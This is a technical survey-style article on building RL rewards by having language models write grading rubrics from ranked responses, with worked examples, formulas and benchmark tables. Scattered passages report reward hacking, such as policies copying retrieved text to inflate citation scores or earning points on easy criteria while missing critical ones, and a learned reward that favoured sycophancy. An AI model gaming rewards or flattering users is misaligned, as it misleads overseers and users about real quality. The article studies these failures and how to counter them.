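# Learning evaluation criteria from ranked sets of model responses in language model training

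## What does it mean to learn evaluation criteria from ranked responses?

Learning evaluation criteria from ranked responses is a way to build the reward for training a language model. It starts with several answers to one prompt, ranked by quality. A language model compares the better answers with the worse ones and writes short, checkable statements of what the better ones have and the worse ones lack. These statements are then used to grade further answers. Most of the work dates from late 2025 and 2026. It grew out of a difficulty in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that received higher rewards.

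Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, and an answer sampled from it during training a *rollout*. In mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to compute because a program can check the final number against the known solution or run the code against tests. No such program exists for medical advice, legal consultations or long research reports. Two good replies to a patient may have almost no sentences in common, and a dangerous reply may differ from a good one only in omitting one warning.

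### A rubric and a judge in place of an answer key

A *rubric* is a list of explicit criteria for evaluating an answer, usually with weights. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to educational measurement, and it means much the same here as it does to a teacher marking essays. Each criterion is one written statement about the answer. A second language model, the *judge*, reads the answer and marks each criterion as met, unmet or, in some systems, partly met. Grading a task with a checkable solution is a special case in which the rubric has a single criterion, "gives the correct result".

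To turn the marks into a reward, most systems add up the weights of the criteria met and divide by the total positive weight. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, a project that trained a model to write research reports, give the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k \, J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

where $r_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight, and $J$ the judge's mark of 0, 0.5 or 1.

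A medical question from the training data of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, makes a convenient example. A man weighing 65 kg has severe acidosis, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The textbook formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but a prudent first dose is about 150. Take three of the criteria, slightly simplified: the answer applies the formula correctly (weight 5); it recommends about 150 over four hours (weight 5); it fails to mention the danger of correcting too fast (weight −1, a penalty, so that meeting it is bad). Suppose an answer arrives at 780, advises giving "part of this" at first without naming an amount, and includes no warning. The marks are 1, 0.5 and 1, and the reward is

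$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 1}{5 + 5} = 0.65.$$

The division puts a prompt with five criteria and a prompt with twenty on the same scale. The denominator leaves out penalties because including the −1 would give a perfect answer a score of 10/9. Gunjal and colleagues divided by the sum of all weights, but avoided this problem by phrasing penalties positively during training ("avoids misinformation"). *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats dividing by the sum of only the positive weights, then clipping the result to between 0 and 1, as the standard choice. It also points out that with any such sum, an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the points on easy ones. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

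### From scores to a training signal

The policy does not learn from the reward directly. In most of this work the training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer ought to do. GRPO dispenses with it by sampling a group of rollouts for the same prompt and using their average as the yardstick. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage is

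$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if it scored above its group's average and less likely if it scored below. Each answer's update is weighted by its distance from that average, measured in the group's standard deviations, and every token (word or piece of a word) in the answer gets the same weight.

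Suppose the policy answers the bicarbonate question four times. All four answers apply the formula and omit the warning. One gives the right dose, two say only "part of this", and one recommends the full 780. The rewards are 0.9, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

Only one of the three criteria affected the mean-subtracted scores there. The formula criterion raised every score by the same amount and the missing warning lowered every score equally, so subtracting the mean removed both effects. *RAR^2* (2026) expresses this as an identity in which an answer's distance from the group mean is the weighted sum of its distances from the mean on each criterion. A physician may well care most about the warning, but no rollout contained it, so the penalty gave the policy no training signal. A criterion's value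 in training depends on the answers being compared as well as on whether the criterion is right, and one that distinguishes between answers in the first week may no longer do so once the policy has improved.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts on which the answers hardly differ. If three of the four rollouts had scored 0.65 and the fourth 0.70, the fourth would have received +1.73, more than the answer with the correct dose received above. With a rubric, that 0.05 difference can come from a single questionable half-mark from the judge.

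### Who writes the criteria

Experts are the obvious people to write evaluation criteria. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Such work is expensive. For *LexRubric*, a benchmark of open-ended Chinese legal questions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned three experts to each question and paid each expert between $44 and $74 per question for a reference answer and a rubric. The total for 872 questions was about $154,000, or $177 a question. At that rate, criteria for the 20,000 medical prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards* would cost about $3.5 million. Even criteria written by experts did not always separate better answers from worse ones. The LexRubric team scored answers from a large, a medium and a small model of one family, repaired rubrics that ranked them in the wrong order or barely distinguished them, and dropped questions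 whose rubrics remained weak. The final benchmark has 649 questions.

A language model can write criteria for a fraction of the cost. *Rubrics as Rewards* takes this approach and sets four requirements for a good rubric. The criteria should be based on expert knowledge or a good substitute for it, and they should cover several aspects of quality, including common errors. Their weights should reflect importance, with factual correctness well above style. Each criterion should also be self-contained, so that a judge can mark it without looking anything up. The *rubric generator*, the model that writes the criteria, produced 7 to 20 of them per prompt. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, with 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as judge.

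The main recipe did not work from the prompt alone, however. The generator also saw a reference answer, as a proxy for expert guidance. Gunjal and colleagues tested what happens without it, training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and evaluating on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward in training | Score on held-out HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
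| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written from prompt and reference answer | 35.9% |

In the three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the weighted sum. This variant did best overall in the authors' experiments. They describe even their weakest rubric as significantly better than the rating against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points, which is weak evidence. The 3.9-point drop when the generator works without the reference answer is more informative, as is a smaller experiment in which removing all penalties from the rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. The authors suggest this is because writing a useful penalty requires anticipating how the model will fail, which is hard to do from a question and an ideal answer.

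A generator that reads actual answers has less to anticipate. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the generator a prompt and a list of answers ranked from most to least preferred, and asks for criteria that explain the ranking. If the data contain only a *preference pair*, two answers with one labelled better, the list has two entries. *CDRRM* (2026) similarly frames the task as finding the short rubric that best explains the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer. This approach is called *contrastive generation*. In the bicarbonate example, a generator that saw the four rollouts in ranked order would have strong reason to write a criterion about the dose but little reason to write one about the formula.

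The one comparison that covers all the options gives mixed evidence on whether comparing responses produces better criteria. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rubrics from different generators pick the better answer on RewardBench-2, a test set of answers with known preferences. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, rubrics written from the prompt alone reached 52.3%, rubrics from the prompt plus one sample answer 64.4%, and rubrics from Chasing the Tail, a 2025 method that compares several strong answers, 61.3%. On this evidence, including one answer helps considerably, and comparing several adds nothing further. With the mid-sized Qwen2.5-32B, however, the comparison method beat the single sample, 59.4% to 54.9%. With the small Qwen2.5-3B it fell to 21.3%, below even the prompt-only rubrics at 29.4%, perhaps because a weak model cannot compare answers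 well. These figures should be read cautiously, because Chasing the Tail was a baseline in a paper proposing a rival method, and because it contrasts good answers with other good answers, whereas OpenRubrics contrasts better answers with worse ones.

### The procedure

Put together, the full procedure has seven steps:

1. *Sample* several answers to a prompt, from the policy itself or from a mix of models.
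2. *Order* them by quality. The result can be a preference pair, a complete ranking, or a few *quality tiers*, which are groups of answers that count as roughly equal and stand above or below the other groups.
3. *Write criteria*: the rubric generator reads the prompt and the ordered answers and proposes statements that account for the order.
4. *Select* the criteria that do tell better answers from worse ones, and weight them.
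5. *Score* rollouts, with the judge marking each criterion.
6. *Train* the policy on the resulting advantages.
7. *Repeat*, since an improved policy gives different answers and makes different mistakes.

Few systems run all seven steps. DR Tulu comes close, and repeats the process at every training step. Its generator, GPT-4.1, reads the prompt, all the rollouts with their search results, and the current criteria. It then writes positive criteria for strengths the rubric does not yet cover and negative criteria for faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score. After the judge scores the rollouts, the software discards every criterion on which they all got the same score and keeps a fixed number of those whose scores vary most. DR Tulu has no separate ordering step, so the generator has to work out which rollouts are stronger. In OpenRubrics, by contrast,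 the data already includes the ranking, and the generator writes its criteria once, before policy training begins.

### How this differs from learning a single score

The same rankings could train an ordinary reward model, which is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

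$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the network's outputs. Training adjusts the network until the preferences in the data become likely. Whatever went into those preferences ends up in the network's weights: accuracy, one hopes, but also a taste for long answers, tidy formatting or the annotators' own opinions. Gunjal and colleagues give this overfitting to surface features as a main reason for looking elsewhere. Someone who wants to know why an answer scored 2.3 has nothing to read.

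Learning evaluation criteria from ranked responses means turning the rankings into written criteria, which are then used to score responses. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list three benefits: people can read what earns reward, they can change it, and the criteria can evolve along with the policy. Reward models can also evolve with the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* already described retraining one on fresh samples from the policy during training. Written criteria take less effort to update, because a generator can add a criterion for a single prompt without retraining anything.

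Rubrics also help the judge somewhat by giving it narrower questions to answer. When Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of different sizes, a 7-billion-parameter judge produced a policy that scored 26.7% with a rubric and 22.0% without. For a 14-billion-parameter judge the difference was 0.1 points, so the benefit does not shrink steadily as judges grow.

The best evidence that a reward learned this way can be read and changed comes from Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, kept 89 that mattered in their experiments, and fitted one weight per criterion so that the weighted sum reproduced a language model's rankings of candidate answers. Because each weight applied to a written criterion, they could check the reward for problems, and they found that it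 favoured sycophancy, in this case shifting an answer towards the user's stated opinion. They replaced that incentive with a penalty, and models trained on the corrected reward did this much less, including on topics absent from the training data. In a second experiment, they used preference labels with a deliberate gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the reward built from weighted criteria reproduced much less of it.

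Their rankings set only the weights, though; the criteria came from the constitution. This probably explains part of the protection, since a fixed list of sensible criteria limits how a bias can affect the evaluation. A generator that has to explain biased rankings could well write the bias down as a criterion, although someone could at least find that criterion and delete it.

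## Where does the quality ordering come from?

A rubric generator writes criteria to fit whatever order it receives. If a worse answer is ranked above a better one, the generator will still find something that only the worse answer has and write a criterion that rewards it. Suppose a labeller reading the answers to the bicarbonate question prefers the one that recommends the full 780 milliequivalents because it sounds more decisive. The generator might then write "commits to a single dose without hedging", which looks reasonable but pushes the policy towards dangerous advice.

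The order can come from people, an existing reward model, a program that checks the outcome, the known strength of the model that wrote each answer, the current rubric, or the generator itself. Each source relies on a different assumption about what makes one answer better than another.

### People, reward models and checkable outcomes

Relying on human labels assumes that a labeller can recognise the better answer and that other competent labellers would mostly agree. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), volunteers who were not required to have expertise compared answers to engineering and cooking questions and disagreed on roughly a quarter to a third of comparisons. Experts do not clearly agree more often. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, pairs of experts marked which criteria an answer met. Their Cohen's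 kappa was 0.59, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, even though marking one criterion should be easier than ranking whole answers.

Some of this disagreement may not be error. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that experts can interpret a task differently, and points to earlier work in which majority voting erased real differences between annotators. If two of three clinicians prefer a brief answer and the third wants a thorough one, a criterion learned from the majority label will require brevity.

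Liu and colleagues order part of their data with a reward model, which is reliable only if the model's scores track quality on the kind of answer being ranked. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with people's choices and found large differences between the models and between subjects. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, and the variance of their scores for a single answer ranged from 3 to 14. This does not prove that the ten would rank answers differently, since a model that scores everything higher would still give the same order. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared rankings directly and found an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.55 between reward models and 0.29 between reward models and people. Ties aside, this means that two reward models order about 78% of pairs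 the same way, and a reward model and people about 65%. The ranked items were words and phrases such as "bike lane", so these figures are only a rough guide to full answers.

A language model can also judge which answer is better. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared model judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 samples.

| Who agreed with whom on the better answer | Agreement | Source |
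|---|---|---|
| Lay annotators with one another | 69.3% (engineering), 77.2% (cooking) | *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* |
| Language-model judge with lay annotators | 62–78% (engineering), 62–80% (cooking) | the same |
| GPT-5-Thinking with the expert majority | 75.3% | *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* |
| Majority of three language-model judges with the expert majority | 69.2% | the same |
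| Public reward model with people's choices | 57–71%, depending on subject | *DualEval* |
| Proprietary reward model with people's choices | 72–88%, depending on subject | the same |

The DualEval figures exclude every pair on which people saw no clear winner, so they overstate the reward models' accuracy. In the expert comparison, three judges pooled together did worse than the best one alone. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compared eight judges on answers containing advertising, likewise concluded that adding judges does not necessarily add independent measurements.

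Ranking answers by a checkable outcome assumes that quality means passing the check. Liu and colleagues do this for prompts with explicit instructions, counting an answer as better if it passes every verification program. The resulting order is hard to dispute, but it has only two levels. It provides no ranking when all the answers pass or all fail, and it leaves out anything the programs don't measure.

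### The current rubric and the generator's own impression

A policy in training produces new rollouts far faster than people can label them, so some systems reuse the rollouts' existing scores. For instance, they can compare the two answers that score highest under the current rubric to find what distinguishes them. This assumes that the current criteria measure quality well enough to rank answers. An answer that is excellent in a way no criterion covers may rank near the bottom, and the criteria generator will then try to identify its flaws.

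The judge's errors carry over too. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that designs training questions and rubrics together, checked five judges against human annotation on 100 criterion marks. The judges matched the annotators on 75% to 86% of the marks, and each tended to err in one direction. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 criteria and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18. The annotators could see the judges' labels, which may have raised the agreement.

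In other systems the generator sorts the answers itself. In DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues prompt it to group responses by quality level before choosing criteria. *EvoRubric* (2026) asks the generator to find strengths of good responses and flaws of bad ones that the existing criteria miss, and leaves it to decide which responses are good. Both methods assume that the generator can recognise quality before it has written the criteria meant to define it. The judge figures in the table above suggest that this assumption often holds but also often fails. When it fails, the model that misjudged the answers also writes the criteria that justify its judgement. As a sensible safeguard, EvoRubric's prompt lets the generator return an empty list if it finds no meaningful gap in the existing criteria.

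### The stronger model's answer as the better one

Answers can be ordered without judging each one by assuming that the stronger model wrote the better answer to each prompt. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. GPT-4o agreed on 80.5% of the pairs. They then used the pairs for preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the preferred kind of answer over the other. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4 with the size labels, and to 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) similarly found that, for reasoning, pairs from a weaker model worked about as well as DeepSeek-R1 answers that a program had sorted by correctness.

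The labels look much less reliable when checked pair by pair. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared size labels with known correct answers for seven sets of pairs. Only 18% to 24% of pairs contained exactly one correct answer. Among those, the larger model's answer was correct 85% to 89% of the time on search tasks, but only 66% to 67% on reasoning tasks. For two DeepSeek-R1 models of 7 and 1.5 billion parameters, this works out to about 16% of pairs in the right order, 8% in the wrong order and 76% with no difference in correctness.

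Preference tuning can tolerate errors in size labels because it combines thousands of pairs, and the errors partly cancel. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. A generator that writes criteria for one prompt receives only the answers to that prompt, so data from other prompts can't offset a wrong order. The success of size labels in preference tuning is therefore weak evidence that they are good enough for writing criteria.

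In **QUBRIC**, Zhang and colleagues contrast one answer from a stronger teacher model with one from the policy. They tell the generator that the teacher's answer is better and ask it for criteria that capture what that answer does well and the policy's answer lacks. They also ask for content the two answers share, reasoning that it is probably essential. No step in this comparison checks whether the teacher's answer is better.

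Before the comparison, four teacher models answer a broad question. The system extracts key points from their answers and rewrites the question as a scenario in which one or two of those points form the only valid core answer. For example, "Explain how can I do machine learning trading" becomes a question about a trading model that is 95% accurate on past data but loses money in live trading. A good answer has to include the point that future information leaked into the training data. A filter then keeps only the questions on which the policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%.

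With Qwen2.5-32B as the policy and 8,000 such questions, the scores on the ArenaHard benchmark were:

| Version of the system | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Full QUBRIC | 76.5 | 58.9 |
| Criteria written from the teacher's answer alone | 71.1 | 53.9 |
| No difficulty filter | 69.7 | 56.1 |
| Rubrics for the original, unrewritten questions | 68.6 | 51.2 |

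Removing the policy's answer as a point of comparison eliminates the gain on hard prompts and shrinks the gain in creative writing from 7.3 points to 2.3. This is good evidence that the contrast helps, although dropping the filter or the rewriting lowers the score on hard prompts even more. On two other instruction-following benchmarks, removing the contrast changes the score by less than half a point.

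**Black-box distillation.** Distillation trains a small student model to acquire the abilities of a larger teacher. The usual on-policy form scores the student's own answers using the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each token, but companies that sell access to their best models often release only text. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, replaced those probabilities with criteria. For each prompt, the generator reads four teacher answers and eight current student rollouts and writes one shared rubric of 4 to 12 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5. A judge marks each rollout without knowing who wrote it, and GRPO updates the student. GPT-5.2 was teacher, generator and judge, and the student was Qwen3-4B. This table gives the student's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems:

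| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.17% |
| Teacher gives each rollout one overall score, no rubric | 62.50% |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 60.79% |
| Rubric from the prompt and teacher answers | 61.39% |
| Rubric from the prompt and student rollouts | 62.25% |
| Rubric from the prompt, four teacher answers and student rollouts | 65.02% |
| The same with one teacher answer | 47.08% |

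Most of the improvement comes from simply training against a strong judge. The full rubric improves on the teacher's overall score by 2.5 points, which is less than one problem out of 30, though the advantage also appears on three other contests, at 2.1 to 2.9 points. The differences between sources of criteria are similarly small, and they may also reflect when the criteria were written, because the first two rubrics in the table were written before training, while the full method writes new ones as the student changes. In a separate comparison with an open teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text-only method averaged 45.9% over the four contests, against 32.8% for standard distillation from token probabilities.

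With a single teacher answer, accuracy falls by 17.9 points, to far below that of a rubric written from the prompt alone. This drop is too large to attribute to chance on one or two problems. Hong and colleagues explain that criteria based on one answer follow the steps of that particular solution, so a rollout that reaches the answer by another valid route fails them.

QUBRIC also benefited from contrasting a single teacher answer with the policy's. Rewriting the questions probably explains the difference, since it leaves little room for a second valid answer. With the original questions, rubric training made the policy worse on hard prompts than it had been before training. One original question asked for a form for editing a user profile, built with the Angular web framework. The generated criteria required particular data fields and a method named "getErrorMessage()". After a naive rewrite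 of the same question, every answer failed three criteria because the models had set up the form in a different but valid way.

### How a criterion comes to describe the teacher

Language models have recognisable habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier trained to identify which model wrote a text was right 59.8% of the time even among four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. If the teacher wrote every top answer and the policy wrote every bottom one, any consistent habit of the teacher separates the two groups as well as a real strength does.

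Suppose a teacher answering medical questions always opens with a one-line summary and always warns against correcting acidosis too fast, and the policy does neither. Both criteria then hold for all of the top answers and none of the bottom ones, so no test that relies on this order can show which of them matters.

Geng and colleagues showed that training on a difference in form alone can greatly change a model's output. They tuned a model that normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per answer on pairs in which the preferred answer had three and the rejected answer two. After tuning, the model wrote 81 per answer, whereas tuning on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at about 6. A criterion marked only as met or unmet would limit this increase, because headings beyond the required number earn nothing, but part of the reward would still depend on headings.

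Sampling the teacher more often fixes only part of this. The four teacher answers in the distillation study come from one model, so they may differ in method but share its habits. The generator's instructions give more weight to qualities the teacher answers share, which would favour shared habits too. To counter this, Hong and colleagues forbid the generator from writing criteria that reward length or the teacher's wording, style or structure, and require it to accept any valid approach when the teacher answers differ. In one case, two of the four used proof by induction and two used direct computation. Hiding each answer's origin from the judge also helps, since revealing it cut accuracy to 61.75%, but it cannot help when the criterion itself describes a habit.

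Comparing answers from the same model is one way to test whether criteria measure quality or resemblance to the teacher. Hong and colleagues did this with rollouts from their trained students and found that the criteria mostly tracked correctness. For 15% of rollouts, the advantage based on the rubric had the opposite sign from the advantage based on actual correctness. When they replaced the rubric with the likelihood that the teacher assigns to the text, which measures how much it resembles the teacher's own writing, the signs conflicted for 60%.

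For its headline figures, the study makes the same comparison using AUC, the probability that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. The rubric scored 0.90 and teacher likelihood 0.35, but the 0.35 holds only for students that had already trained on rubrics. On the untrained student's rollouts, likelihood reached 0.66, so resembling the teacher was a fair guide to correctness before training. The student also imitated the teacher somewhat early in training, when its likely next tokens moved towards the teacher's before drifting away again. Hong and colleagues think it picked up the teacher's formatting and conventions first.

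Mathematics is a favourable case because each rubric gave heavy weight to whether the final answer was correct. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the method raised the student's score from 83.3 to 84.9, compared with 84.5 for the teacher's overall score. Open-ended tasks, where criteria are harder to verify, are left to future work.

### Pairs, full rankings and tiers

A preference pair contains a single comparison. A strict ranking of $n$ answers implies $n(n-1)/2$ of them, which is 28 for eight answers. If the same eight answers fall into quality tiers of 3, 2 and 3, the order implies

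$$3 \times 2 + 3 \times 3 + 2 \times 3 = 21$$

comparisons. The other seven are between answers in the same tier: three pairs in the top tier, one in the middle and three in the bottom. A strict ranking settles these seven as well, and they are the ones most likely to be wrong.

Ranking teacher answers above student rollouts creates two tiers. With four teacher answers and eight rollouts, this ranking gives 32 comparisons, each between a teacher answer and a rollout, but it does not rank the rollouts against each other. GRPO uses only the 28 comparisons among the rollouts. A criterion that every teacher answer meets and every rollout fails therefore fits the ranking perfectly but gives the policy no training signal. This is one reason Zhang and colleagues filter out questions that the policy nearly always fails.

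When answers of nearly equal quality are ranked, chance differences between them can look like reasons for the order. Suppose there are 20 features unrelated to quality, such as mentioning a date or ending on a question, and each appears in any given answer with probability one half. In a pair, a given feature fits the order, meaning that it is present in the "better" answer and absent from the "worse" one, with probability 1/4. The chance that at least one of the 20 fits is $1 - (3/4)^{20}$, or 99.7%, so the generator will almost always find an explanation, even if a coin toss decided the order. With three answers above and three below, a feature fits perfectly with probability 1/64, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so drops to 27%. With four above and eight below, it is about 0.5%. Larger tiers therefore protect against chance differences, but not against a teacher's habits,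 which appear in every one of its answers.

Measurements suggest that the sources of quality orderings are least reliable when answers are close in quality. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that ratings from reward models and language-model judges correlated much less with human ratings on answers of similar quality. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) studied people's comparisons between models and found that ties were more common when the quality margin was smaller (a correlation of −0.575). It estimated that identifying the better of two nearly tied models would take thousands of judgements. A strict ranking of answers often orders similarly close answers using one score.

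Longer rankings are also more fragile when their order is noisy. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on comparisons ranked by how strong the preference was. With half the strength values randomly shuffled, the method did worse than a baseline that ignores strength, while a version that ranked only two comparisons at a time was much more robust.

Statistical models of preference can allow for ties explicitly. *TODO* (2024) adapts a 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model in which one answer has to beat the other by a margin $\alpha$:

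$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b - \alpha)}}$$

The probability of a tie is 1 minus the combined probability that $a$ or $b$ wins. For two equally good answers and $\alpha = 0.5$, each wins 38% of the time and 24% of comparisons are ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that if labellers must choose between tied answers and do so at random, the learned reward misstates how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Liu and colleagues force such a choice in OpenRubrics by converting any available preference signal, including real-valued scores, into a strict ranking.

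How often responses tie depends heavily on the scoring scale. *IdeaReward* (2026) had 21 automatic evaluators score research ideas. Language-model judges restricted to whole-number ratings often gave identical scores in more than 40% to 60% of comparisons, whereas reward models with decimal scores tied far less. Decimals alone do not make a score more accurate, so a gap of 0.01 between two answers may be noise. A system that builds tiers from decimal scores needs a minimum gap for treating two answers as different, ideally based on how often people agree with the ranking of answers that far apart. Whole-number ratings produce tiers without such a rule, but the boundaries depend on the judge. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench*, for example, differed widely in how often they declared a tie.

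## How are ordered responses turned into written criteria?

Researchers had language models describe how two sets of texts differ before they used such descriptions as rewards. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), Ruiqi Zhong and co-authors showed GPT-3 samples from two collections and had it complete a sentence about the difference with a phrase such as "is military-related". A second model then checked each description on a larger set of samples, and the system favoured descriptions that were true more often of one collection than the other. On 54 classification tasks, a mid-sized GPT-3 matched the human description 7% of the time without extra training. Fine-tuning and checking raised this to 61%.

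*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) applied the same idea to preferences. A language model reads pairs of answers, each marked with the one people preferred, and proposes principles that would explain each choice. The system groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each reproduces the recorded choices. This produces a short list of principles for the whole data set. Most newer methods also propose criteria and then check them, but they write a separate rubric for each prompt. The generator therefore has only a handful of answers to compare, whereas Zhong and co-authors could use whole collections.

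### OpenRubrics

In OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues have the generator, GPT-4.1-Mini, turn the ranked answers into criteria in three steps:

1. *Extract explicit requirements.* The generator lists every demand in the prompt, such as a length limit or a format. These become "hard rules".
2. *Find specific differences.* It looks for concrete qualities that make higher-ranked answers better than lower-ranked ones. It compares neighbours in the list as well as the top answers with the rest. Notes about the topic are fine at this stage.
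3. *Abstract.* It turns every note into a "principle" that would apply in any domain. A criterion that names a fact, person, event or topic is invalid, and so is one that refers to an answer by its position.

Only the principles depend on the ranking, because a generator could write the hard rules without seeing any answers. The comparison therefore contributes only what remains after the third step.

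The abstraction step can make a criterion harder to apply. In the bicarbonate example from the first section, the criterion that separated the answers was a dose of about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. Abstraction would replace this with something like "adjusts a calculated result for practical safety". A judge can apply that only if it already knows what a safe dose is, whereas Gunjal and colleagues wanted criteria that a judge could mark without outside knowledge. But an abstract criterion is less likely to fail a valid answer that takes a different approach, which was the problem Hong and colleagues had when they wrote criteria from a single teacher answer.

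One published case shows how the two kinds of criterion work together. The prompt asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric has three hard rules, including the paragraph limit, and five principles, such as using original expressions and keeping a consistent tone. Two rival reward models preferred a longer answer that broke the limit. The judge with the rubric checked the limit first and chose the answer that met it. The paragraph limit decided the choice, and the five principles would suit almost any piece of creative writing, so the case is weak evidence for the value of comparing answers.

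**The filter.** Since a generator can nearly always find some explanation for an order, Liu and colleagues test each rubric against the ranking that produced it. For each pair in a list of $M$ answers, a judge reads the whole rubric and both answers and predicts which answer ranks higher. The rubric's accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\text{number of pairs judged in the right order}}{M(M-1)/2}$$

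and the rubric passes if this is at least 0.5. A second filter then removes every pair that the judge got wrong, so that only correctly judged pairs remain as training examples.

The first threshold is very lenient, because guessing would get half the pairs right on average. A list of four answers has six pairs, and a judge that tossed a coin for each would get at least three right 66% of the time. The second filter matters more, since it guarantees that no remaining example contradicts its label. But it also hides failures, because a rubric that explains only three of six pairs stays in the data set with those three, while the filter removes the other three.

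The filters do the same thing for a list of two answers, because the accuracy can only be 0 or 1. Much of the data consists of such pairs. From UltraFeedback, a public collection of scored answers, the researchers took only the highest- and lowest-scoring answer to each prompt. For science and medical questions, they sampled answers from several models, ranked them with two reward models, and kept the best and the worst. Using only the extremes makes the order more trustworthy, because rankings are least reliable between answers of similar quality. It also means the generator rarely has to explain why a good answer is better than a fairly good one.

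Passing the filter is only modest evidence that a rubric is good. A capable judge may identify the better answer without the rubric. Because the judge reads all the criteria together, a rubric can also pass with one useful criterion and several useless ones. The next section covers testing criteria one at a time.

Liu and colleagues used the filtered data to fine-tune two copies of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. One learned to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other learned to judge a pair of answers with that rubric. Together they averaged 70.1% across ten tests of picking the better answer, compared with 61.7% for the best competing system of similar size. Taking the majority of five judgements raised the average to 73.0%.

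An untuned Qwen3-8B doing both jobs scored 57.7%. The authors attribute the 12.4-point difference to contrastive generation and filtering, but the comparison does not establish this, because the tuned models had also learned from a large set of rubrics and judgements by commercial models. That training might have helped even if GPT-4.1-Mini had written the rubrics without seeing any answers, a case the experiments did not test.

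The benefits of using the judge to train a policy were smaller. The researchers used it to label preference pairs and tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The model's score on HealthBench rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.7 using the better of two competing reward models. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, its score rose from 77.3 to 79.5, while a competing method that rewards answers using checklists reached 78.6.

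### Profiling each answer first

A generator that reads two answers and writes a rubric in one step may fall back on what good answers usually look like. *CDRRM* found signs of this in existing rubric data, where most rubrics contained at least seven criteria. Randomly deleting a few criteria from the training rubrics and retraining the reward model changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 points from a baseline of 95.65%, so many of the criteria evidently contributed little.

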